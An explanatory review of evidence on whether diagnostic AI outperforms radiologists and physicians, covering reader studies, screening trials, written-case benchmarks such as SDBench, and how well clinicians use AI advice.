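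Saha and colleagues limited this problem by requiring at least three years of follow-up, with a median of five. Any remaining bias counts against both the AI and the recruited radiologists, so it could make the AI look worse than it is compared with routine care. It probably doesn't explain the AI's lead over the recruited radiologists.

Two smaller studies also compared a prostate AI with routine readings, and neither clearly shows that the AI did better. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* tested a commercial product on 252 patients at six UK sites. The AI had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.95 for radiologists working with a hospital team. The researchers assumed that patients with a negative MRI and no biopsy did not have cancer, which favors the radiologists because any cancers they missed in those patients would be counted as correct readings.

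In *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, all 959 patients had a biopsy, and 86.5% had significant cancer. The AUCs (0.763 and 0.739) did not differ significantly. The radiologists found more of the cancers (96.0% against 91.3%), and the AI cleared more of the men without significant cancer (37.2% against 20.9%). This suggests that they differed mainly in how readily they called a scan positive.

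### Other limits of reader studies

PANORAMA's readers also had no clinical history, previous imaging or laboratory results, and could not ask a colleague. The AI beat them at reading isolated scans, but unlike PI-CAI, PANORAMA did not compare the AI with the original reports. If the pattern is similar to PI-CAI's, the AI's lead of 0.04 in AUC could easily shrink or disappear in routine care.

The study's design may also help the readers in other ways. Hunsaker and colleagues note that PANORAMA's radiologists knew they were looking for pancreatic cancer. In routine work, a radiologist may come across it on a scan ordered for another reason, with a dozen other organs to check. An AI examines the pancreas the same way whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so its advantage could be larger on such scans.

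Disease is also far more common in reader studies than in practice. This raises the share of alarms that are correct, though it doesn't by itself change sensitivity, specificity or AUC. Across all 1,130 test patients in PANORAMA, the AI had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 83.5%. In the reader study, 37% of the patients had cancer, and at that rate about 75% of the AI's alarms would be correct. Hunsaker and colleagues put the rate at 1.56% among people under surveillance because of their family history, and at that rate only about 8% would be correct. Radiologists with similar sensitivity and specificity would have the same problem, so this is mainly an objection to using the AI for screening and much less to the claim that it beat them.

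LUNA25 averages the results of 65 radiologists, but three of them did at least as well as the AI. Only a second set of cases could show whether those three are really better than the AI at judging nodules.

The AI in PI-CAI averaged the outputs of five systems, and the AI in PANORAMA averaged three. Averaging cancels some of each system's errors, and it should do the same for people. But both studies mainly compared the AI with individual radiologists, not with the combined score of several radiologists on the same patient. This is reasonable for a hospital, which can run five networks cheaply but can't employ five radiologists per scan. However, it doesn't show whether the AI found anything in the images that a group of experts would have missed.

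Doctors already suspected prostate cancer in all the men in PI-CAI, so the results may not carry over to men without symptoms or a raised PSA. LUNA25 is stronger in this respect because its nodules came from screening trials.

Together, the three studies support the claim that AI outperforms the average radiologist at reading an isolated scan, a task radiologists practice. They don't yet support the claim that it outperforms the best radiologists or routine care. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, adds that neither PANDA nor PANORAMA shows that using the AI leads to earlier diagnosis or longer survival.

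### From one question to the whole scan

Each AI in these studies answers one question about one kind of scan, whereas a radiologist reading an abdominal CT has to notice anything that might be wrong. In September 2026, *Science* published a paper on RADAR, a system that attempts this broader task. RADAR, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy (which also developed PANDA) and a hospital in Hangzhou, covers 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures. Its developers' summary, *RADAR*, reports that the system learned from more than 400,000 contrast-enhanced scans and doctors' reports on them.

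*Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese press report by 新智元, puts the AI's average AUC at 0.913 for the 146 findings. In a test against 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, the AI was more accurate on average than 23 of them and less accurate than three senior ones. This result is close to the LUNA25 result and covers far more of what radiologists do. But the article mentions pathology as the reference standard for only two groups of patients, with four kinds of cancer, and gives no reference standard for the test against radiologists.

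### General-purpose models

Chatbots and other general-purpose models have done much worse than these specialized systems, although they are improving quickly. The best-known test is Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India. The first version, in September 2025, had 50 difficult CT, MRI and X-ray cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, 30%.

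Two months later, the same laboratory tested a new Google model on the same cases. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that the model scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface with a setting for longer reasoning. Gemini correctly diagnosed an appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a folded bowel. It located the appendix, described the signs of inflammation around it and ruled out similar conditions.

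In 2026, the laboratory released a larger version with 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the new scoring. Models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know," which scores zero. Confident answers earn full points if correct and lose the same number if wrong. Out of a possible 2,000 points, the radiologists scored 988.7 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

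Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, and on accuracy alone it almost matched the radiologists. Much of the remaining gap therefore came from models answering cases they should have declined. Several would have scored considerably higher if they had declined more often. The weakest were the open-weight models (which anyone can download) and those trained specifically for medicine. They attempted nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with confidence.

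These results will date quickly. Anthropic has already replaced Claude Fable 5 with a newer version, and a model from November 2025 was nearly as accurate as radiologists. RadLE also tests something different from LUNA25 and PI-CAI. Its cases are deliberately rare or difficult, and the reader has to name the disease, whereas the specialized systems only had to score one possibility. PI-CAI's AI could not do RadLE's task, and a general-purpose model could do badly on it and still be useful for common findings.

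In June 2026, radiologists also outperformed AI models on chest X-rays, a more ordinary task. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), both radiologists were more accurate than every model on a set balanced between X-rays with and without the finding in question. Without that balance, a model that always answered "yes" could have beaten them.

The researchers also covered the area marked as containing the finding to see whether the answers changed. The models that used the image changed only 19% to 36% of their correct answers, which suggests that they often relied on something else. But the models' rates fell between those of the two radiologists, which differed almost threefold. When two radiologists checked 120 of the marked areas, they thought fewer than half covered the main location of the finding.

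### Where general-purpose models go wrong

*ABRA* (2026) helps to separate failures to find lesions in images from other problems. Models operate the kind of software that radiologists use to view scans, mark lesions and submit a report. Ten models scored between 0.69 and 1.00 at marking lesions correctly when the researchers supplied the correct findings, but between 0.00 and 0.25 when they had to find the lesions in the images themselves. They could use the software but usually failed to find what to mark. They did better at choosing a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for suspicion on breast images, with scores of up to 0.64 from the images alone.

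Vision is also the main remaining weakness on tasks that need no medical training. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four similar questions, and on average those models got every question in a group right four times in a row only 86% of the time.

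Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. Longer reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with errors on text. Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 73% partly reflects those models' weaknesses. None of the images were medical scans. Still, the finding fits *ABRA*, and it suggests that better reasoning alone will not make a general-purpose model into a good radiologist.

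Specialized systems have an advantage in this area. PI-CAI's AI learned from 9,207 prostate examinations with known outcomes, and it could use differences in the images too slight for anyone to describe. So the strongest evidence that AI exceeds radiologists at their own work comes from specialized systems, and their results are very little evidence of how well a chatbot would perform.

### Screening trials

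The largest tests of AI in routine care are in breast screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. The two best-known studies, MASAI in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany, compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who did not. Neither tested whether AI alone is better than a radiologist, because people still decided which women to call back.

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its false-positive rate was almost the same (1.5% against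 1.4%).

The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026 and covered interval cancers, those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). This showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the trial's 20% margin, but did not show that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

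Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screen. Some were probably dangerous cancers that radiologists caught a round earlier, and others might never have harmed the woman. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, and it will take later screening rounds to tell them apart.

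The design also makes it hard to say what the AI contributed. The AI sorted the mammograms, marked suspicious areas and told radiologists which women were at high risk, and any of these could have helped them. The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most women without a detectable loss of accuracy. That is valuable where radiologists are scarce, but it doesn't show that the AI is better than a radiologist.

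PRAIM, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use AI. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an adjusted difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also called back slightly fewer women when using AI. Because the radiologists chose when to use it, the two groups of examinations may have differed in ways that the adjustment did not remove. PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it shows AI working at scale in ordinary clinics.

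PRAIM's alerts come closer to comparing the AI with a radiologist. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert prompting a second look. It did so in 3,959 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of those women had breast cancer. The AI had flagged cancers that one radiologist initially missed, though the second reader might have caught some of them anyway. Comparing accuracy would also require knowing how many cancers the radiologists found and the AI missed, and what happened to the women whose alerts the radiologists dismissed.

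## Diagnosis from written cases: language models against physicians

General-purpose language models still struggle to find lesions on scans, but they do much better when someone has already described the case in words. Most earlier tests of language models on written cases did not include doctors for comparison, but two studies published in *Science* in 2026 did. A group at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, tested OpenAI models on six sets of cases, one drawn from real patients in the hospital's emergency department. Microsoft tested a system that has to request the evidence piece by piece. The AI outscored the doctors in both studies, by margins of a few points to about 60. The margins tended to be smaller when the doctors' task was close to their usual work.

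### Five sets of prepared cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used o1-preview for the first five sets. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and several generations of models have replaced it since, so its scores are a poor guide to the limits of current AI.

The first set was 143 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). These are hard cases published for teaching, each with a confirmed diagnosis, and developers of diagnostic software have tested their programs on them since the 1950s. The model read each case and produced a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's illness. Two physicians compared the lists with the published answers. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and ranked first in 52%. On 101 cases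 that doctors had diagnosed in an earlier study, the model did better than the doctors, whether the researchers counted only the first diagnosis or the first ten. It also chose the right test to order next in 87.5% of 136 cases.

For the next three sets, the researchers compared the model's scores with those that doctors and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had received in earlier studies.

| Cases | Measure | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors | Doctors with GPT-4 |
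|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases | Answers with a perfect mark for written reasoning | 98% | 59% | 35% | not tested |
| Five treatment cases | Median score | 89% | 42% | 34% | 41% |
| Six diagnostic cases | Median score | 97% | 92% | 74% | 76% |

The doctors in the first row are attending physicians, who have finished their training. Residents, who are still in training, got a perfect mark 22% of the time.

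These scores partly measure how thorough the written answers are. The mark for written reasoning is higher for those who fully explain how they reached a diagnosis, which a language model does readily and a busy doctor often doesn't. Twenty-five physicians wrote the scoring guide for the treatment cases. Other doctors typically earn a third of its points, so it probably gives credit for many steps that doctors would take without mentioning them.

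On the teaching cases, the researchers also measured the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those too dangerous to overlook, that each list included at the start of the case. The model's median was 92%, not significantly higher than that of attending physicians, residents or GPT-4. On the six diagnostic cases, the model scored an estimated 20 points higher than doctors using ordinary references, but this lead was not quite significant (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 41) because six cases are too few to measure it well. The abstract's statement that the model outperformed physician baselines "in all experiments" is therefore a little too strong.

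The abstract also mentions a baseline of hundreds of physicians. Most of them were in the baseline for the fifth experiment, which consisted of 553 practitioners, 492 of them physicians. They had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result in five primary care cases. An expert panel set the reference probabilities after reviewing the literature. The model's estimates were about as good as GPT-4's and varied much less than people's. The model was clearly better than the practitioners on one question, about poor blood supply to the heart. The sixth experiment used real patients and a baseline of two doctors.

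### Seventy-six emergency patients

The group's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes how they set up the sixth experiment. They randomly selected 80 patients who had come to Beth Israel's emergency department within a two-week period and been admitted to a general ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them. For each patient, the researchers copied text from the electronic record at three points:

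- **Triage:** a nurse's notes, with the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, and the nurse's presumptive diagnosis.
- **Emergency evaluation:** the emergency doctor's history, examination and reasoning, with laboratory results and imaging reports.
- **Admission:** the notes of the doctors who took over the patient's care, including their assessment and plan.

At each point, two attending internists (specialists in general adult medicine) each gave a differential diagnosis. Two OpenAI models, o1 (the full version of o1-preview) and the older GPT-4o, did the same.

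Two other internists each read the patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down a final diagnosis. They settled any disagreements in person, then graded all the lists against the agreed diagnosis without knowing who had written them. To hide differences in style, software had extracted the diagnoses, spelled out abbreviations and cut each list to five items. Lists received 0 to 5 points, and a score of 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close. The table gives the percentage of patients for whom the list scored 4 or 5, with patient counts calculated from those percentages.

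| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The model correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better doctor at triage and two more at admission. Differences were significant only at the first two stages.

The blinding mostly worked. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or an AI, one grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. But when the first grader did guess, he or she was right about 93% of the time, correctly identifying the source of 15.2% of all the lists. Both graders co-wrote the paper, and a preference for either side could have influenced their marks on the lists they recognized. Recognizing one list in seven is probably not enough to explain the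 lead at triage, but it could easily explain a difference of two patients at admission.

The reference standard is only loosely independent of the two doctors, because it is still a judgment by internists. But the graders knew how each illness had turned out, which nobody could have known at triage. If the graders shared some habits of thought with the doctors, this would have helped the doctors rather than the model.

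Internists do not normally diagnose patients from a triage nurse's notes, and the study did not test emergency physicians. Internists do routinely diagnose newly admitted patients from the emergency department's notes, and at that stage the model's lead over the better doctor almost disappeared. Practice may not be the reason, since the record by then also contained more test results and the treating doctors' own conclusions, which the model and the internists could both adopt. The study did not score those conclusions, so it could not compare the model with routine care, as was done in the comparison where the prostate AI lost its lead.

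The preprint's title and abstract described the model's performance as "superhuman". The published title begins with "Performance", and its abstract does not use the word "superhuman". The results had hardly changed (the preprint gave 65.8% for o1 at triage), so the new wording describes much the same evidence more cautiously. The caution is justified because the comparison can show only that the model is better than two doctors, who are a very small sample of the profession and were not specialists in emergency medicine.

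### A case revealed step by step

Brodeur and colleagues gave the model and the doctors whatever was in the record at each stage. A doctor with a real patient also has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft built its test, SDBench, around those decisions, using 304 NEJM cases from 2017 to 2025. It first described the test in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025).

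Each case begins with two or three sentences. In one case, the only information at the start is that a 29-year-old woman is in the hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and that antibiotics have not helped. The person or AI being tested can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what they ask for. It refuses vague requests, so someone who wants blood results has to name the test.

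Doctors often ask for tests that the patient never had. At first the Gatekeeper replied that these results were not available, but people could infer from this that they were on the wrong track, so the researchers had it make up plausible results instead. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

The simulation also charges $300 for each visit, defined as any series of questions before the next test order. To price the tests, a language model translates each order into a standard US billing code and looks it up in a large health system's 2023 price list.

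A second language model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis. The Judge was OpenAI's o3, which was also the model behind Microsoft's best results in the preprint, so its scores might have been biased toward its own answers. To check, in-house physicians graded 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. They disagreed with the Judge on five, and in four of those the Judge had been too strict.

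Microsoft's own entrant, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has a single language model play five members of a medical panel. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and a third argues against the current favorite. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

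Nori and colleagues illustrate the difference with a patient who drank hand sanitizer while in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal. Without the panel, o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and other tests costing a total of $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. From the first round, the panel considered poisons available in a hospital, and it asked the patient about hand sanitizer. The patient confirmed drinking it, and the diagnosis cost $795 in total.

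### Scores with and without references

For the 2025 preprint, Microsoft recruited 21 doctors in the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. All were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals. They used the same Gatekeeper through a text chat, with no limit on time or the number of tests. They could not use search engines or other outside sources, because the published cases are online. They averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases, taking about 12 minutes and spending $2,963 per case.

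With o3, MAI-DxO scored 79.9% at $2,396 per case, and 85.5% in a more expensive version that combined several panels. The best of the 21 doctors scored 41%. The AI scores cover all 304 cases and the doctors saw only 56 of them, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the choice of cases does not explain the gap. AI beat every doctor on this test, but not in the reader studies of lung nodules and whole-body findings.

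The version published in *Science* in October 2026 made the comparison fairer. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it reported scores for doctors with textbooks and online references and for doctors without them. It also added a set of more typical emergency cases.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors without references | Doctors with references |
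|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases, 2025 preprint | 80% to 85.5% | 20% | not tested |
| NEJM cases, 2026 | 83% | 22% | 36% |

On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, references raised the doctors' scores on the NEJM cases by about 14 points, a little less than a quarter of the 61-point gap. The 2025 result therefore overstated the AI's advantage over doctors as they really work, but most of the advantage remained.

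The emergency set addresses a more serious weakness of the preprint. None of the NEJM patients is healthy or has a trivial complaint, so a system that always favors rare diagnoses would do well on them, and Nori and colleagues said they did not know whether their results would hold for everyday conditions. On the emergency cases, the doctors scored 11 points higher than they had with references on the NEJM cases. The AI scored 3 points lower, possibly because the journal picks instructive cases with definite answers, while an ordinary emergency visit can end without one. Still, the AI's 33-point lead on common cases is much better evidence about tasks doctors practice than its 47-point lead on the NEJM cases.

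It is also a much bigger lead than o1 had over the Boston internists. The AI was newer. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that MAI-DxO did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Microsoft's doctors also had a less familiar task, because they had to extract each fact from a chat program and then commit to one answer, whereas the Boston internists read ordinary hospital notes. Some of the difference may come from the interface, which probably suits a language model better than a doctor.

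According to the same report, the emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of visits to Beth Israel's emergency department. Both studies' evidence on emergency patients therefore comes from one hospital.

Most of the diagnostic skill comes from the underlying models rather than the panel. In the preprint, o3 scored 78.6% alone and 81.9% with the standard panel, a difference that was not statistically significant. For o3, the panel mainly reduced the average cost, from $7,850 to $4,735. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

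### One doctor, a specialist or a hospital

A primary care doctor who saw one of the NEJM patients would take a history, order some first tests and refer the patient to a specialist. The specialist would order further tests and might consult several colleagues. On SDBench, the generalist has to do all of this alone. Judged by the three questions from the section on unfamiliar questions, solving such a case from start to finish is partly an unpracticed task for generalists. They are trained for the early part and do it at work, but they are rarely responsible for the later part and probably get little feedback on it, since someone else makes the final diagnosis.

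Nori and colleagues acknowledge this in a passage headed "Explaining superhuman performance". They argue that medicine is too large for anyone to master, so doctors divide into generalists, who know a little about many fields, and specialists, who know one field well. They say language models combine both kinds of knowledge, and that it would be unrealistic to expect a single doctor to match them across the full range of NEJM cases. They then ask whether researchers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists". They leave this open but say the answer will help define the role of AI in medicine. The 2026 study did not test specialists or teams either.

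The right baseline depends on the claim. Nori and colleagues point to clinics in remote or poor areas, where a generalist may have nobody to refer a patient to. One doctor with reference books is the right baseline for those clinics, so the result of 83% against 36% is relevant evidence. It isn't evidence that the AI knows more about blood cancers than a hematologist or would do better than a hospital. The title of Microsoft's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), suggests an ambition to outperform specialists and hospitals too.

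SDBench couldn't show that an AI is better than a hospital, because the correct answer in each NEJM case is the diagnosis that the patient's doctors eventually confirmed. The treating team would score 100% by definition, while the AI scored 83%, missing about one in six diagnoses. The comparison is also unfair to the AI, because the team had access to the patient, sometimes for weeks, and the journal does not publish cases that nobody solved.

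A fair test would give a team and the AI the same new cases and use later follow-up to settle the diagnosis. A smaller improvement would be to let the generalist refer the patient to a real specialist for a fee, since the simulation already charges for tests. The score would then reflect how well doctors choose whom to ask, which is a large part of what generalists do with difficult patients.

### Second opinions, text and training data

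The Science Media Centre, a British press office, collected comments on the Boston study in *Expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to the press release's wording that the AI outperformed doctors "in emergency room decisions". The doctors and the model gave second opinions on stored records and made no decisions about patients in front of them.

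Brodeur and colleagues agree. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency doctors are often less concerned with the exact diagnosis than with how urgent the case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. The objection limits the result to one part of the job but does not undermine the comparison of accuracy. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist at the University of Edinburgh, thinks these systems are starting to look useful for second opinions, especially when a doctor needs to consider a wider range of diagnoses.

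Several of the experts also pointed out that the model worked only from text, with no scans, heart tracings or patient to examine. The doctors in the study had only text too, but this put them at more of a disadvantage because they normally see how ill a patient looks, while the model lost nothing it would usually have. Producing the text also took human skill. A nurse or doctor had listened to the patient, decided which findings mattered and written them down, and a radiologist had read the scans. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the prepared cases, which clinicians had tidied up for teaching, may overstate how well models do with messier records.

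Microsoft plans a study that would address part of this problem. Patients at Beth Israel will talk to MAI-DxO directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who evaluate the same patients independently. The doctors will have their usual advantages, and the AI will have to take the history itself.

The models may also have been trained on the answers, because the NEJM cases are published. Brodeur and colleagues compared cases from before and after October 2023, when o1-preview's main training data ended. The model's list contained the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.59). But the percentages imply that only 34 of the 143 cases were later ones. With so few, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 10 points higher on the later cases to 23 points higher on the earlier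 ones, so the comparison can't rule out a fair amount of memorization.

Memorization is less of a concern for other results. The six diagnostic cases in the third row of the first table have never been public, and the model scored 97% on them. The emergency patients' records were also private, so memorization is very unlikely to explain the triage results. Nori and colleagues set aside their 56 most recent cases to check for memorization, since most of them appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did at least as well on these as on the rest. This safeguard was presumably weaker in the 2026 study, because newer models have later training data and could have seen more of the cases.

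Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, raised the question of whether the model's errors are scattered at random or fall mainly on older people, patients who do not speak English or those with unusual symptoms. Neither study resolves this, and Brodeur and colleagues did not analyze which patients the model got wrong. An average of 67% is compatible with either pattern, and a hospital would need to know which one applies before relying on the model.

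### Long lists and early conclusions

In the emergency experiment, doctors and the model could each list up to five diagnoses, and a list counted as correct if any of them was right. A doctor who thinks the answer is clear has little reason to list all five. Suppose a doctor and a model are equally good at ranking diagnoses, with the first choice right in 40% of cases and each further choice right in another 7%. A doctor who stops at three would score 54% and a model that always lists five would score 68%, a difference close to the gap at triage. The main article does not report how long the doctors' lists were, so list length could explain some of the model's lead.

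Long lists of possible diagnoses can't explain Microsoft's results, because SDBench accepts only one final diagnosis. A model's ability to get the right answer therefore does not depend on them. A good list is also meant to keep a doctor from overlooking other serious possibilities while the answer is still uncertain, and neither study's main score measures this.

A third study from 2026 suggests that models are much weaker at differential diagnosis. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested leading language models on several stages of clinical reasoning and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in April, two weeks before the Boston study appeared. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but did worse at producing a differential. According to a summary by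 M3 Global Research, they tended to settle on one diagnosis while several were still possible. Rao and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own.

This seems to contradict Brodeur and colleagues, whose model had its biggest lead over the better doctor at triage, when the least was known about the patient. But the two groups scored the lists differently. Rao and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a list scores well only if it includes the conditions a doctor should consider and leaves out those that don't fit. A list that contains the eventual answer but omits two other dangerous possibilities would get full marks from Brodeur's group and a poor score from Rao's. The measure in Brodeur's study closest to Rao's is the count of cannot-miss diagnoses, on which o1-preview had no significant advantage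 over doctors.

Nori and colleagues also saw o3 settle too early on a diagnosis, antibiotic toxicity, in the patient who had drunk hand sanitizer. Partly for this reason, they had one panel member argue against the leading diagnosis. The standard panel raised o3's accuracy by only about 3 points, so settling too early seems to have caused few wrong final diagnoses on those cases. It may do more harm in an emergency department, where doctors often have to treat a dangerous possibility before they can confirm it.

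## Can clinicians tell when a more accurate system is right?

Hospitals that use diagnostic AI mostly give its answer to a clinician, who can accept or reject it. If the AI is usually more accurate than the clinician, this review improves on the AI's accuracy only when the clinician can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. The cardiologists who used EchoNext did not manage this and scored lower than the network alone.

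### Two rates and a formula

How well a clinician uses advice depends on how often they follow it when it is correct and how often they reject it when it is wrong. It is easy to do well on only one of these, by always accepting the advice or always rejecting it.

If each case has one right answer, the accuracy of the clinician and the system together is

team accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *c*,

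where *p* is the system's accuracy, *a* is the share of correct advice that the clinician follows, *r* is the share of wrong advice that they reject, and *c* is their chance of being right after rejecting it. The first term counts the correct answers that the clinician accepts, and the second counts the wrong ones that they replace with the right answer. (On a yes-or-no question *c* is 1, because only one other answer is left.)

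Take some invented values: *p* = 0.80, *a* = 0.85, *r* = 0.40 and *c* = 0.50. The team's accuracy is

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.72,

compared with 80% for the system alone. In 100 cases, the clinician discards 12 correct answers and rescues four wrong ones. Catching more errors would not be enough to close the gap. A clinician who rejected every wrong answer but still discarded 15% of the correct ones would reach only 78%.

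The team does better than the system when the rescues outnumber the losses, which happens when

*r* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / ((1 − *p*) × *c*).

The left side is how many times likelier the clinician is to reject wrong advice than correct advice. In the example it is 2.7, and it would have to be more than 8. The requirement rises steeply as the system improves:

| System's accuracy | Ratio needed if *c* is 0.50 |
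|---|---|
| 60% | 3 |
| 80% | 8 |
| 90% | 18 |
| 95% | 38 |

Doing better than the clinician alone is a much easier test. In the example, a doctor who would score 60% unaided gains 12 points from the advice, but patients would have done better with the system's answers alone.

### The early evidence

The best-known early trial, by Goh and colleagues (2024), found almost no benefit from giving doctors GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how fifty physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

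We can't tell from an overall score whether the doctors rejected good advice or never asked for it. On the five treatment cases in the previous section, doctors who had access to GPT-4 scored nearly as well as GPT-4 alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was more accurate. One reason, according to the formula, is that a more accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to wrongly override.

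### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

A doctor who can see how a model reached its diagnosis ought to spot mistakes more easily. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images for each. They had to type a diagnosis instead of choosing from the quiz's options.

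The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no help. The other three saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. The table gives ranges because they reported the rates separately for correct and incorrect explanations.

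| Advice shown | GPT-4's accuracy | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Gain over no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81% to 90% | 69% to 75% | 5.0 points, not significant |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first diagnosis | 75% to 88% | 20% to 37% | 2.5 points, not significant |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 70% | 12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses no more often than those who saw little or no reasoning. They did better than that group partly because they followed more of the correct advice and partly because GPT-4 was right on 16 of their 20 cases, compared with 15 for the other group.

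The researchers tried to remove the second effect in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for GPT-4's correctness. But when they kept only the cases on which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, that advantage was no longer significant. They point out that this excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference. The 70% rejection rate comes from only four wrong diagnoses, so a different set of cases could easily change it.

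The ranked list did worst, although it resembles how doctors are taught to think. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in three of them the correct diagnosis was second on the list. Radiologists still gave the wrong first diagnosis at least 63% of the time across those seven cases. The researchers suggest that people stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

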